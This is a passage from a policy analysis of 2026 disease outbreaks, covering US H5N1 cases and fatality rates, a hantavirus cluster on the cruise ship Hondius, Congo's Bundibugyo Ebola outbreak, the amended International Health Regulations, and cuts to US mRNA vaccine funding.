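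According to ECDC (2026), the European Union's disease-control agency, 998 people worldwide had confirmed H5N1 infections between 2003 and April 2026, and 477 (48 percent) died. The death rate among American cases is much lower. ECDC's assessment of 1 December, which appears in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026), counts 76 human H5 infections in 13 states since April 2024. Three of those people (4 percent) have died. Forty-six of the 76 had been exposed to dairy cattle and 24 to poultry farms. CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) describes most of the infections as mild and says that all three people who died were at higher risk because of age or other illnesses.

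The two fatality rates differ by a factor of 12, and neither is an infection fatality rate. Doctors in many countries find H5N1 mainly in patients who are very ill, while American health departments have also tested farm workers with sore eyes. The strains also differ. A virus that adapted to spread between people could become more or less deadly.

Five of the American infections occurred in Washington and Oregon in October and November 2026. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) reports that one of these patients was the first person to die after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings. None of the patients' close contacts is known to have caught the virus. CDC still rates the risk to the public as low, and a joint assessment by the UN's food and health agencies and the World Organisation for Animal Health (FAO/WHO/WOAH, 2026) had given the same rating worldwide in May.

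"Low" fairly describes the danger to most people today, but a health ministry can't use that rating to decide how much to spend on preparation. Suppose H5N1 began to spread easily, infected 30 percent of Americans and killed 0.4 percent of those infected, a tenth of the death rate among confirmed American cases. About 400,000 people would die, 13 times as many as in an average flu season. Even a 1 percent chance of that outcome each year would add 4,000 expected deaths a year.

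The most useful steps now are small. ECDC recommends monitoring exposed people and testing them readily, which would show early whether the virus had begun to spread between people. It also notes that officials released no epidemiological details about the latest Oregon case. Canada bought 500,000 doses of an H5N1 vaccine in early 2025, mainly for people likely to come into contact with infected animals.

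The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *HPAI A(H5) Scenario-Based US Human Health Risk Assessment* (2026) takes an approach that would help governments avoid the mistake of 1976. It defines a series of scenarios and reports which one matches the current evidence. In late May, that was Scenario 2, with spread mainly among animals and no new human infections. The autumn cases don't fit that description. A government could plan a response to each scenario in advance instead of inventing one during an emergency.

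### Hantavirus and Ebola in 2026

On 2 May 2026, WHO received a report of severe respiratory illness on the cruise ship Hondius, which had 147 people on board. Two days later, WHO's *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026) listed seven confirmed or suspected cases, three of them fatal. The cause was Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between people. There was no vaccine or specific treatment, and nobody knew for sure how far the infection had spread.

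The Star's *Hantavirus outbreak from cruise ship officially ends* (2026) reports that health authorities traced more than 650 contacts in 33 countries and territories. They quarantined 317 people at high risk and asked 336 others to monitor themselves. By July, the outbreak was over, with 13 cases and three deaths, according to WHO's *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026). Everyone with a confirmed infection had been on the ship.

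The quarantine caused little disruption, even if it was arguably unnecessary because the virus never spread further. Even if all 317 people stayed isolated for the full 42 days of follow-up, the total would be about 13,000 person-days, the same as one day of lockdown in a town of 13,000 people. The case fatality rate fell from 43 percent on 4 May to 23 percent, so a government that had based its policy on the first figure would have overestimated the danger.

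Genetic sequencing suggested that the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had begun in February, months before officials declared it on 15 May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). Doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid, and the first Ebola tests were for a more common species than the one responsible, Bundibugyo virus.

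The counts in the table come from *Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) for June, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) for July, Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) for August, and a later WHO update for December.

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths | Deaths per confirmed case | Doubling time since the previous date |
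|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | 344 | 60 | 17% | – |
| 15 July | 2,124 | 828 | 39% | 16 days |
| 16 August | 5,021 | 2,378 | 47% | 26 days |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 49% | 82 days |

Here the case fatality rate rose, whereas on the cruise ship it fell. Some patients who were alive on 3 June died later, and responders may also have found more of the deaths outside hospitals. A government that waited for the rate to settle would have waited until August, when there were 15 times as many cases as in early June.

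Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) reports that WHO learned of a suspected outbreak on 5 May and waited ten days for confirmatory tests before announcing it. If cases were already doubling every 16 days, they grew by about half during the wait. The undetected spread before 5 May mattered far more, because at the same rate an outbreak that began in mid-February would have grown about thirtyfold by then. The early growth rate is uncertain, since testing expanded in June and July, but faster detection would almost certainly have saved more time than a faster announcement.

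Some critics blame the slow detection on cuts in American foreign aid and the closure of the US Agency for International Development, while others say WHO shared the news too slowly. The region also had armed conflict, and samples had to travel to a laboratory in Kinshasa. Think Global Health doesn't establish how much each factor contributed. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026) describe warning signals their monitoring network reported from the region in the weeks before the declaration, so better use of existing information might have helped.

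WHO acted quickly once it had confirmation. On 17 May its director-general declared an international emergency based on eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases. He cited "significant uncertainties" about the number of infections as one of his reasons, in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that many cases remained undetected. He was the first WHO chief to declare such an emergency before consulting the expert committee, according to Chronicle.lu's *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months*.

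In the same statement, WHO told other countries not to close their borders, because travellers would switch to unmonitored crossings. This advice is closer than it seems to the travel limits that Norman and colleagues recommended for a new virus in 2020, since WHO also wanted to stop international travel by patients and, for 21 days, by their contacts. People with Ebola rarely infect others before they have symptoms, so tracing and monitoring can work. These measures are much less reliable for a respiratory virus that spreads before people feel ill.

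Uganda had 15 confirmed cases by early June and soon stopped the spread. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised its rapid control and called the outbreak's growth in Congo a grave concern. The comparison is imperfect because Uganda had fewer cases to trace and no comparable war in the affected area. In Congo, 60 to 70 percent of new cases in August were people nobody had been monitoring as contacts. Weekly follow-up has since ranged from 79 to 84 percent of known contacts, below the target of 95 percent.

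Doctors in Congo are also acting before they have full evidence. No approved vaccine exists for Bundibugyo virus. Ervebo, a vaccine against the more common Ebola species, is safe, but nobody knows whether it works against Bundibugyo. WHO (2026) therefore supported a clinical trial alongside wider use of the vaccine. The trial should show whether Ervebo works, and if it does, some people will already have been protected.

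### New international rules and American vaccine funding

The amended International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how countries report outbreaks, came into force in September 2025. They add a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. Because high risk is enough, WHO can declare one before these things happen, and the definition sets no minimum fatality rate. WHO decided that the Ebola outbreak did not qualify. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026, but it still notified WHO of that autumn's H5N1 infections in Washington.

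A declaration costs little and is easy to withdraw, but it doesn't pay for nurses or laboratories. Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, said early pledges for the Ebola response had fallen from $500 million to $290 million within a week.

WHO member states adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It can't take effect until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs developed from them. They now aim to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". The draft covers any pathogen that could spread steadily among humans and cause a pandemic emergency. If the final definition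 requires more proof of danger, countries may share samples too late for manufacturers to start early.

The United States has cut funding for one of the fastest ways to make a vaccine. In May 2025, its health department cancelled about $766 million in awards to Moderna for mRNA vaccines against H5N1 and other pandemic flu strains. In August, it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well enough against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. The department also announced a $500 million programme for vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses, which it hopes will protect against many strains.

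COVID-19 vaccines' protection against infection faded quickly, so research on broader vaccines is worthwhile. But the vaccines prevented severe illness much better than infection, and speed matters most when a pathogen is new. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine entered human trials 66 days after scientists published the virus's genome, whereas manufacturers usually need about six months to make a flu vaccine in hens' eggs. In December 2025, CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, agreed to pay up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of Moderna's pandemic flu vaccine. This keeps the vaccine in development but replaces only a small part of the American funding, which was also meant to prepare for production.
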